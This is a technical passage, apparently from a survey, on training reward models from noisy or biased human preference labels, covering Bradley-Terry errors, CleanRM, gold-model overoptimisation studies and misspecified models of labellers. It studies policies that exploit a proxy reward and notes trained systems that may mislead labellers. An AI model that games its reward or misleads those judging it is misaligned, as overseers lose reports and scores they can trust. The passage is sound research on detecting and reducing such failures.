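Sun and colleagues also ran more than 12,000 experiments, varying the language model, the dataset, the error rate and the number of labels. They used existing reward models in place of people's true preferences, and a program added errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. Between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong, a range they describe as realistic for people. At an error rate of 38%, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is about 17.

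One study compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with classifiers that see one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. A classifier's log-odds for a win serve as the answer's score. Each model then chose the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and a reward model that represented the truth scored its choice.

The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. The errors followed exactly the formula that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so using the correct formula evidently didn't guarantee the best results from 40,000 labels.

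Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, object that turning comparisons into wins and losses ignores what each answer was compared with. A good answer counts as a loss if it was paired with an excellent one. This may even out when answers are paired at random, but it won't if a developer systematically pairs good answers with excellent ones.

The experimental setup also favours the argument for order consistency, since choosing the best of 500 answers depends only on their order. The experiments don't show that getting the order right is enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, and random labelling errors distort those gaps.

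### When some answers are harder to judge

A constant slip rate is itself an idealisation. Pan and colleagues contrast two cases. When a user asks to move a meeting to 10 a.m. and one reply moves it to 2 p.m., hardly anyone will choose the wrong reply. Labels will vary much more when one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy.

Uneven error rates can reverse the order of two answers even when most labels for every pair are correct. Suppose a medical question has three answers. Answer A is correct but technical, B is readable and partly correct, and C is plainly wrong, so the true order is A, B, C. Labellers who can't follow A mostly guess, so they err 45% of the time when comparing A with B and 40% when comparing A with C, but only 5% when comparing B with C.

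With equal numbers of labels for each pair, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 57.5%. B wins 45% against A and 95% against C, an average of 70%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives scores of about 1.06 for A, 1.43 for B and 0 for C, so B, the partly correct answer, ranks first. A classifier that predicts wins would make the same mistake. More labels would make the scores more precise without correcting the ranking.

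Guessing pulls A's results towards 50%, even though no labeller in this example is biased against technical answers. This lowers the score of a good answer and would raise the score of a bad one. A policy trained on such scores would learn to avoid correct answers that are hard to check, and to prefer bad answers that are hard to check over obviously bad ones.

Sun and colleagues assume that errors become rarer as the reward gap widens. This rules out labellers like these, who err more often between A and C than between B and C, even though the gap between A and C is wider.

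Muslimani and colleagues propose a loss that avoids this reversal. It derives from the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of pairs matches a person's. For one label, the loss is

1 − tanh(α · (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and α controls its steepness. As α grows, the loss approaches 0 for each pair the reward model orders as the label does and 2 for each pair it orders the other way.

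If the loss for one label is L, the loss for the opposite label is 2 − L. When labellers slip on a particular pair with probability ε, the average loss for that pair is

(1 − ε)L + ε(2 − L) = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)L

Slips therefore add a constant and multiply the loss by a positive number, as long as ε is below one half. The multiplier can differ from pair to pair, but a reward model that orders every pair correctly makes every L zero and so still minimises the total. For the medical question, the correct order A, B, C is again the best fit.

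The usual Bradley-Terry loss doesn't have this property. Its penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a prediction that the label contradicts, so a few mistaken labels on easy-looking pairs can shift the scores a lot. However, for large α, the tanh loss gives almost no information about the spacing between answers.

The guarantee also requires a reward model that can order every pair correctly. Suppose a reward model can only favour longer answers or shorter ones. In 60 of 100 pairs the longer answer is better, but these pairs are hard and labellers err 40% of the time. In the other 40 pairs the shorter answer is better, and labellers err 5% of the time. With perfect labels, the model would learn to favour longer answers and get 60 pairs right. With these error-prone labels, on average 38 favour the longer answer and 62 the shorter, so the model learns to favour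 shorter answers and gets only 40 pairs right.

Item-dependent errors stop averaging out when the reward model has to pool pairs with different error rates and can't fit all of them. With one label per pair, some pooling is unavoidable. If labellers are wrong more than half the time on some kind of pair, their errors are a bias rather than random slips, and even a perfectly flexible model will learn the wrong order for those pairs.

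Muslimani and colleagues tested the tanh loss on simulated control tasks with labels from people. In Lunar Lander, where a craft has to touch down between two flags, they trained on 148 labels from one person. The craft reached the landing pad 70% of the time with the tanh loss and 50% with the usual loss, but with ten runs of each, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The differences on two other tasks, a robot arm and a hopping robot, weren't significant either.

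The difference was clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. With labels that preferred faster laps, the tanh loss produced an average lap of 271 seconds, compared with 278 for the usual loss. But the researchers took these labels from recorded lap times, not from fallible people. The reward model had only one adjustable weight, for progress along the track, and couldn't fit every pair. Under the usual loss, the pairs the model got wrong cancelled out the rest, and the weight ended up at 0.5, compared with 7.0 under the tanh loss. The result is good evidence about a reward model that is too simple, but less direct evidence about labelling errors.

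### How many trusted labels a correction needs

Correcting item-dependent errors requires knowing roughly how common they are for each kind of item, and noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate this. Suppose labellers mark 70% of a group of similar answers as good. This could happen if all the answers are good and labellers err 30% of the time, but also if 75% are good and labellers err 10% of the time.

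A modest number of trusted labels is enough to estimate a constant error rate. An expert who checks 400 labels and finds 40 wrong can estimate the rate at 10%, give or take about three percentage points. If error rates differ between jokes, proofs and tax advice, she needs to check about 400 labels in each category for similar precision, and more if the rates also vary within categories.

Pan and colleagues' method, CleanRM, trains a network to estimate two error rates for each answer instead of setting categories by hand: the chance that labellers call the answer bad if it is good, and the chance that they call it good if it is bad. It then uses these rates to adjust the noisy labels so that they match the true label on average. For example, if both rates are 10%, a label of 1 for "good" becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125.

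The method then matches the adjusted labels to a small trusted set, pairing answers that are similar in content. It changes the estimated error rates until the match is as close as possible. Finally, it trains the reward model with a corrected loss like the one above, using a separate pair of error rates for each answer.

To test it, the researchers took three datasets of rated answers, reduced the ratings to good or bad, and kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set. They flipped some of the other training labels, at rates that depended on another model's predictions for each answer. The table shows R² on unaltered labels, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

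| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The idealisation that errors occur at a single rate helped on every dataset, but it gave well under half of CleanRM's improvement on two of them and only slightly more than half on HelpSteer. CleanRM's lead over the best rival was much smaller, particularly on UltraFeedback.

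CleanRM also improved the policy. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B with each reward model and tried to provoke it into harmful answers. On one standard test, another language model judged 79% of the answers safe with CleanRM, 75% with the best competing method and 67% with no correction.

On UltraFeedback, the gains from adding trusted labels levelled off at about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training labels. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, that would be 3,000 trusted labels. The right number depends on the error rate. Extra trusted labels made almost no difference when 5% of labels were wrong, but a clear difference at 15%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they did little at 20%, perhaps because the noisy labels had become the main limitation.

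A developer can get trusted labels from experts or by asking several people about the same item. The second method is most expensive when labellers err often, which is also when it is most needed. If labellers err independently 20% of the time, the majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. If they err 40% of the time, the majority of five is wrong about 32% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 65 labels per item.

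The trusted labels in these experiments were also easier to obtain than trusted labels would be in practice, because they were just the labels that the researchers had left unaltered. GPT-4 had produced the original ratings in UltraFeedback. The results show that CleanRM can undo much of the damage from errors that researchers add to a dataset. Whether it does as well against the errors people make depends on finding labels without those errors.

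## A perfect simulated labeller in place of people

Labels free of human error are hard to find, so many researchers replace people with a program whose preferences they know exactly. In Norton's terms, the program is an idealising system. It can label as many pairs as a researcher wants and score the trained policy, but it is hard to know which of its properties also hold for human labellers.

### Gold models and proxies

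Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure how far a policy can improve against a reward model before its actual quality falls. The reward model's score often keeps rising past that point, which researchers call overoptimisation. Ibarz and colleagues had seen it in Atari games, but measuring it carefully with people is expensive, because a curve needs many points and each point needs many judgements. For example, telling a policy that beats the starting policy 60% of the time from one that beats it 55% of the time takes about 780 judgements of each, if a difference counts as detected at twice its standard error.

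Gao and colleagues therefore took a reward model with six billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier project that trained language models on people's preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. This model, which they called the gold model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these labels for testing and fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to the rest. These had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

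The gold scores count as true only because the experiment defines them that way. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose the best of ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge".

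### How the gold score rises and falls

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of n is called best-of-n selection. It changes no language model, but it does change which answers come out, and one can calculate the KL divergence from the starting policy directly. Rank the starting policy's answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the log of this density over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for those answers,

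KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on the square root of this divergence, d = √KL. For best-of-n selection the curve is

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted to the data. The starting policy's average score is set at 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the height, but that is the position.)

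The researchers plotted their fitted coefficients without printing the values, so the table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from more than about 148 answers gives worse answers on average, even though the proxy scores them higher. The gold score would fall back to the starting policy's level at about 24 million answers.

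Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted their results up to n = 60,000 well, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

For reinforcement learning the best-fitting curve was

gold score = d(α − β log d)

which peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the peak is 1.11 at a KL divergence of 55, and the score falls to 0.66 at a divergence of 225. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for both the rise and the fall, so a safe divergence for one method can't be carried over to the other. The formula also can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

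Larger proxies had smaller values of β. In the best-of-n example, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak from 1 to 1.25 and moves it from 148 answers to about 1,400. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, changing where training ended on the curve but not the curve itself. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

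### Why the score falls

Random error in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x is then

x · V(gold) / (V(gold) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the error has half the variance of the gold score, two-thirds of any rise in the proxy score is real. The policy improves less than the proxy score suggests, but it never gets worse.

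Gao and colleagues expected that most of the fall came from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if the longer answer were always better in the training pairs, the proxy would learn to reward length. Optimisation would then produce answers much longer than any in those pairs, and the extra length would no longer improve them. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment didn't isolate it.

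It also suggests collecting fresh labels as the policy changes. If a developer splits training into k equal rounds and fits a new proxy before each, the reinforcement learning formula implies that the final gold score rises by βd log k. In the example above, four rounds would add about 1.5 at d = 7.4, more than doubling the score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to d. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test.

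### Label noise and newer gold models

The gold model's labels contained no errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and two sets of labels, one clean and one with 25% of the labels flipped. They chose 25% because human labellers often disagree at about that rate or higher.

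However, the rate at which two people disagree differs from the rate at which each makes errors. Two labellers with the same preferences would disagree on about 25% of pairs if each independently mislabelled 15% of them. If each mislabelled 25%, they would disagree on 37.5%, near the top of the 25–40% range that Coste and colleagues cite.

The researchers tested whether an ensemble, a group of five proxies trained on the same labels from different random starts, would prevent overoptimisation. They combined the five scores by averaging them, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose four proxies score an answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score a rival at 1.5. The first answer ranks higher by the average (2 to 1.5), but the rival ranks higher by the lowest score (1.5 to 1) and by the average minus half the variance (1.5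 to 0).

In best-of-n selection with clean labels, all three methods prevented overoptimisation. With noisy labels, the two cautious methods still prevented it but averaging did not, a failure that an experiment with only clean labels would have missed. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single proxies with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

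In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. With noisy labels and a single proxy, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, and the policy improved much less.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements of which answer is better in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

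Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the number of labels more closely in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They fitted proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, roughly in line with √(log M).

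They derived this rate from a simple model in which the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large, the ceiling is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. A thousand times as many labels raise it by only 38%. If K is smaller than the logarithm, extra labels don't raise the ceiling at all.

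Aouad and colleagues also drew a second set of labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and kept everything else the same. The slow growth persisted, but the fit was looser. For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones. With the noisy labels, log M without the square root fitted about as well.

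These errors were more common than those of Coste and colleagues but less serious, because the Bradley-Terry formula concentrates them on pairs with similar scores. If Coste and colleagues' flips were spread evenly across pairs, the better answer won 75% of the time, however much better it was. Experiments that "add noise" can therefore differ considerably. Aouad and colleagues took their prompts from a public collection of human comparisons but generated the preference labels with the gold model, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

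### Simulated teachers with built-in flaws

Another approach is to give the program some human weaknesses. The simulated teachers in B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark, compare clips of simulated robots by their true reward, but they can make random mistakes, skip some comparisons or call a tie. They can also be short-sighted, giving more weight to later steps in a clip. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one after it. A clip that earns 4, 0 and 0 then has a weighted total of 1, while one that earns 0, 0 and 2 has a total of 2. The teacher prefers the second clip, although the first earns twice as much. This is a bias, since the teacher will make the same mistake every time.

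Lindner and El-Assady called B-Pref a promising step but complained that none of its simulated flaws was grounded in research on cognitive biases, and that it didn't use human data. The complaint matters most when researchers use B-Pref to choose between methods. If one method handles labellers' mistakes better and another handles their short-sightedness better, the choice depends on how common each flaw is among real labellers, which B-Pref doesn't measure. But if a method fails under even mild versions of every flaw, researchers have reason to be cautious about it even without knowing those rates.

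Simulation can also make some feedback look easier to give than it is. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback for ten control tasks: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. The program made descriptions by grouping similar situations and actions into clusters and reporting each cluster's average true reward.

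With error-free feedback, descriptions and preferences between them generally gave the best results. This is weak evidence for asking people for descriptions, because nobody can report the average reward of 10,000 clusters. The program also left out comparisons between clips whose total rewards differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which people would probably find the hardest. Metz and colleagues added errors by disturbing the underlying rewards, so wrong labels occurred mostly in close comparisons. They recommend studies with people to set realistic values.

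A simulated labeller can help researchers drop another idealisation. Most reward modelling relies on the assumption that people judge each step of a clip independently and add up the results. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) removed this assumption in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. In one of their tasks, reaching a treasure earned a reward only if the agent had already collected a key, and the agent's current position didn't show whether it had. They used a program as the labeller because experiments with people are costly. Since they had written the rule themselves, they could check whether a reward model with a memory had recovered it. The experiments could not show how often, or in what way, people's judgements depend on earlier events.

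The practice remains common. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used four simulated walking and running tasks to test a method for grouping robot users with similar preferences. They report that its advantages held at several levels of "injected human noise". The researchers chose those levels, so the result shows robustness to the errors they added, which may differ from those people make.

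### Does failure with perfect labels carry over?

Perfect labels are sometimes worse for training than real ones, so training that fails with perfect labels won't necessarily fail with real ones. Researchers often argue that it will when they defend the use of simulated labellers.

Unanimous labels disable DPO's KL penalty, so a researcher who tested DPO on perfect labels would find a real failure. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the penalty also fails when many people label each pair and some disagree. Noiseless labels can also contain less information than noisy ones about how much better one option is than another.

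The argument works better for goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns the wrong goal even though its reward was correct throughout training. Suppose an agent in a video game earns a reward for touching a coin, and every training level has the coin at the right end. An agent that learns to seek the coin and an agent that learns to run right will behave identically in training, so they will earn the same reward. In a new level with the coin in the middle, the agent that learned to run right runs past it.

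In this case, the failure carries over to noisy labels for the same levels. The two goals produce identical clips, so a labeller who judges by the coin and sometimes makes mistakes can't favour one goal over the other. The failure might not carry over if people could do more than label the clips they are given. A person might notice that the coin never moves and ask for a level where it does, and clips from that level would distinguish the two goals.

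Within their model, Aouad and colleagues' ceiling also applies to both perfect and noisy labellers, because their proof uses only the fact that labels contain no information about answers that nobody compared. The ceiling still depends on the assumption that rewards are independent and normally distributed. The gold scores they examined for four test prompts weren't normally distributed, but the predicted growth with M still fitted well.

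Coste and colleagues found that single proxies also overoptimised when 25% of labels were wrong, so overoptimisation doesn't depend on perfect labels. It is less clear how much of the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments occurred because their perfect labels left out how far apart the gold scores were. They tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but got noisier results and went back to perfect labels. Coste and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure the effect of this omission either, because random flips don't restore the missing information.

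### From the gold model to people

These experiments show that overoptimisation doesn't require errors in human judgement. A reward model can cause it even when every label agrees with the standard later used to judge the policy. The experiments also show the shape of the curve for particular models, prompts and training methods. The best-of-n formula correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, so it is unlikely to fit by accident.

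The effect may differ in size with people. The peak depends on how well a proxy can imitate the labeller, and a small language model may imitate a larger one more easily than it imitates a person. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 design for both the gold model and the proxies, and warned that their results might not transfer because reward models tend to resemble one another. Aouad and colleagues reduced this concern by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families, but all of them are still language models. Similarity between the gold model and the proxies would make overoptimisation look milder than it is with people. Labels that don't record how far apart two answers are could make it look worse, so we don't know whether the simulated curve understates or overstates overoptimisation.

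The gold model also can't reproduce cases where labellers choose something other than what they want, including when the trained system misleads them. Replacing the simulated labeller with people can change the result even in a video game with a known score. This happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where Ibarz and colleagues' labellers marked down deaths, an effect that no error rate for the simulated labeller would have predicted.

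A matched study would have people and a gold model label the same pairs of answers. Some people would judge the same pair twice, to estimate how often they make mistakes. Adding errors to the gold model's labels at those rates would give a third set of labels. The researchers would then train the same proxy on each set, from the same starting point and with the pairs in the same order, as Aouad and colleagues did for clean and noisy labels. If the curve for the human labels differed from the curve for the noisy gold labels, the rate of random error would not explain the difference.

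People would also have to judge the resulting policies at several KL divergences on both sides of the expected peak. At 780 judgements per point, ten points on each of three curves would take 23,400 judgements, on top of the thousands of comparisons needed to train a proxy that beats chance. The gold model should score the same answers to show whether its scores peak in the same place as the human judgements.

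The judges would need more time or expertise than the original labellers. If both groups preferred confident answers to correct ones, the judges' ratings could keep rising as the answers got worse, and the researchers would miss the overoptimisation they set out to measure.

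## Systematic errors in a labeller's judgement

Unlike random mistakes, biases don't average out with more labels. A developer also can't correct them from the labels alone, because the same choices could come from a labeller who is biased or from one who wants something different.

### A taste for long answers

Suppose a labeller compares two answers to a question about pensions. Answer A is worth 1.0 and has 300 words, while answer B is worth 1.5 and has 100. Without noticing, she adds 0.5 for every hundred words, so A seems to be worth 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 and B 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. With β = 1, she picks A 62% of the time, when without the bias she would have picked it 38% of the time.

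The table compares her with an unbiased labeller who clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. It gives the chance that most of the labels favour A, the worse answer.

| Labels for the pair | Biased labeller | Unbiased labeller with 10% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 40% |
| 5 | 72% | 32% |
| 25 | 90% | 16% |
| 101 | 99% | 2% |

If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the policy trained on the biased labels writes A about 150 times as often as B. It may also start writing answers longer than any that people labelled. If the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond that range, a worthless answer of 1,000 words scores 5, compared with 2 for B. Testing the reward model on held-back labels from the same person wouldn't expose the problem, because the reward model predicts her choices as well as any model could.

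### The closest fit

A flexible reward model fits these labels exactly, and its only error is in how it interprets them. A simpler one may be unable to fit them. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes how the data arose. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White showed that, under fairly general conditions, fitting such a model by maximum likelihood converges to the member of the assumed family that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to maximum likelihood fitting, and Pukdee and colleagues' result about Bradley-Terry scores is an example of what White described.

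Suppose a developer tries to keep length out of the reward model by scoring answers only on their correct facts, at w points each. Labellers value a fact at 1 point, but they also add 0.5 per hundred words. In some pairs, the answer with one more fact is a hundred words longer, and labellers pick it 82% of the time. In others, it is a hundred words shorter, and they pick it 62% of the time. No single value of w produces both rates. The fitted w is 0.94 if the two kinds of pair are equally common, 1.37 if nine pairs in ten are of the first kind, and 0.58 if only one in ten is.

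The closest fit is therefore the one that best predicts choices on the pairs in the dataset, and it may be far from what people want. More data makes the developer surer of 1.37 but doesn't move the estimate towards 1. White also derived a standard error that remains valid when the model is wrong, but it measures uncertainty about the closest fit, not how far that fit is from the truth.

### What a person wants and how she errs

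*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives an example of a repeated error. A man walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The usual model of random error treats each day's choice as independent. If the model gives route A a 10% chance each day, it gives the four walks together a one-in-10,000 chance and still predicts route B on the fifth day.

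Laidlaw and Dragan instead treat the walker's whole policy as a single random draw, with better policies more likely, so that his past choices help to predict his next one. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, this predicted people's moves far better than the usual model. But Laidlaw and Dragan already knew what the players were trying to achieve. Someone who has to infer the walker's goal might reasonably conclude that he likes route A.

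In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward, representing what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill, habits and biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

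A labeller who picks long answers might want quality but overrate length, or she might want length and judge it correctly. She might also have no preferences and follow a fixed rule, or she might always pick the answer she likes least. All four explanations predict the same labels for every pair she could see. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's behaviour completely, so collecting more labels can't show which explanation is right.

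When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour if the pair fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But the fixed rule with no wants is just the behaviour plus a few lines of code, and so is an account in which the person wants whatever she does. These absurd accounts are therefore among the simplest (Proposition 7). Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also barely lengthens the program, so a sensible account of a person is about as simple as one in which she wants the exact opposite (Proposition 8).

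Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their propositions require a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Still, if the reversed reward is about equally simple, a preference for simplicity can't exclude it.

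The argument may prove too much, because it would also apply to physics. A program that computes the whole history of the universe could be relabelled as a starting condition with no laws of nature, adding almost nothing to its length. Yet physicists do discover laws, so either they too rely on assumptions beyond simplicity, or the length of the shortest program is a poor measure of a theory's simplicity.

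A more practical reply is that a few modest assumptions about people may be enough. If we assume that people choose what they want more often than not, we can rule out the possibility that a labeller hates everything she picks. If we also assume that nobody wants filler, we can add empty sentences to an answer and count any preference for the padded version as a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observing behaviour can't establish them. They hope that a minimal set, with enough data, will suffice. They note that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree. The Bradley-Terry model's assumption that labellers are unbiased is also normative, but much stronger.

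### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Any model of human error will be imperfect, so it matters how much harm small inaccuracies in the model can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations, in which a learner watches a person act and infers her reward. They measured how wrong the model was by the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the learner assumes she acts.

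Their first result is a discouraging one about actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person who differs from the model as little as one likes in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The construction gives the person a slight bias at exactly the recorded actions. Suppose the dataset contains a steering angle of 12.37 degrees, and drivers with one unusual reward strongly favour that angle over 12.36 or 12.38. This preference covers such a narrow range that it hardly affects the overall probabilities, but it makes the recorded angle much stronger evidence for the unusual reward than the learner's model of the driver implies. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to match the dataset.

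Their second result excludes such spikes. It requires the log of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c. Under this condition, for example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because her reward for chocolate went up. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, over the situations she meets.

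Choosing between two answers is simple enough that we can apply the bound to the labeller who likes long answers. Suppose the true gap between A and B could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, and labels are unlimited. If her bonus were only 0.1 per hundred words, D would be about 0.005 and c about 0.22. The squared error could then be at most 0.044, so the inferred gap would be off by no more than 0.21 and B would still rank first. With her real bonus of 0.5, D is 0.12 and c is 0.15, which gives a bound of 1.6. Squared errors in that range can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out, and the learner does get the order wrong.

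Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which their condition fails. But in their experiments with simulated biases and demonstrations from real people, small errors in the model of the human produced only small errors in the inferred reward.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) set a stricter standard by asking which errors in the assumed model of a person's behaviour do no harm, given unlimited data. An error is harmless if the learnt reward has the same best policies as the true one or, in a more demanding version, ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that a model meets this standard exactly when the person behaves as it would predict for some reward equivalent to the true one.

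A mistake about β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a labeller who likes long answers behaves like an unbiased labeller whose reward includes a bonus for length, and this bonus changes the ranking.

By this standard, the assumption that people always act optimally is not robust to any misspecification. Under this assumption, all rewards with the same best policies predict the same behaviour. If a person behaves in any other way, the learner can fit that behaviour only with a reward that has different best policies. The Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to choices among many actions, is robust to many kinds of misspecification.

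Neither model is robust to mistakes about how much a person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world. Suppose she values a reward one step away at half its worth, although on reflection she would endorse 90%. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 one step later, she takes the 1, because she values the later reward at only 0.75. An observer who assumes the 90% figure infers that the later reward is less than 1.11, when it is actually 1.5.

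Hong and colleagues nevertheless derive bounds for both of these errors. Their bounds are compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Skalse and Abate require exact equivalence. If the person discounted at 89% instead of 90%, the observer would be wrong only when the later reward was worth between 1.111 and 1.124 times as much as the earlier one. That difference is enough to fail the exact standard, but few decisions would depend on it.

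Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, separated the harm done by a bias from the harm done by misunderstanding it. Because no one has access to a real person's true reward, they simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or convinced that they could control random events. A learner that treated such a person's mistakes as random noise could estimate her reward less accurately than if it had ignored her behaviour.

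This can happen with the labeller who favours length. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that A is better by 0.5 or that B is, and considers no other possibilities. She collects 100 labels, and 62 favour A. If she assumes the labeller is unbiased, the odds that A is better rise to about 160,000 to 1. If she knows about the bonus, she expects 82% of labels to favour A if A is better and 62% if B is. The same labels then give odds of about 46,000 to 1 that B is better.

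A bias can even help the learner if the learner models it correctly. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes speed, so her behaviour reveals that preference, whereas a rational driver may behave the same way whether or not she likes speed. Chan and colleagues simulated people in small random environments with 64 possible rewards and gave the learner the correct model of each person. For every kind of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was some strength at which the learner learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. They also found evidence that knowing the type of bias, without its exact strength, is better than assuming noise.

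### What people's preferences depend on

Knox and colleagues tested whether people's preferences between clips depend on regret, as they propose, or on total reward, as most methods assume. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (total reward + V(end))

where V is the most the agent could still earn from a position. Suppose a delivery van starts at a position worth 40. In one clip it crosses three cells of brick road towards its destination, which costs 6 and takes it to a position worth 46, so its regret is 0. In another it drives three cells the wrong way on a cheaper road, which costs only 3 but leaves it at a position worth 37, with a regret of 6. The second clip has the higher total reward, but few people would prefer it.

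Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road. The researchers set these amounts, so they knew what participants were supposed to want. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

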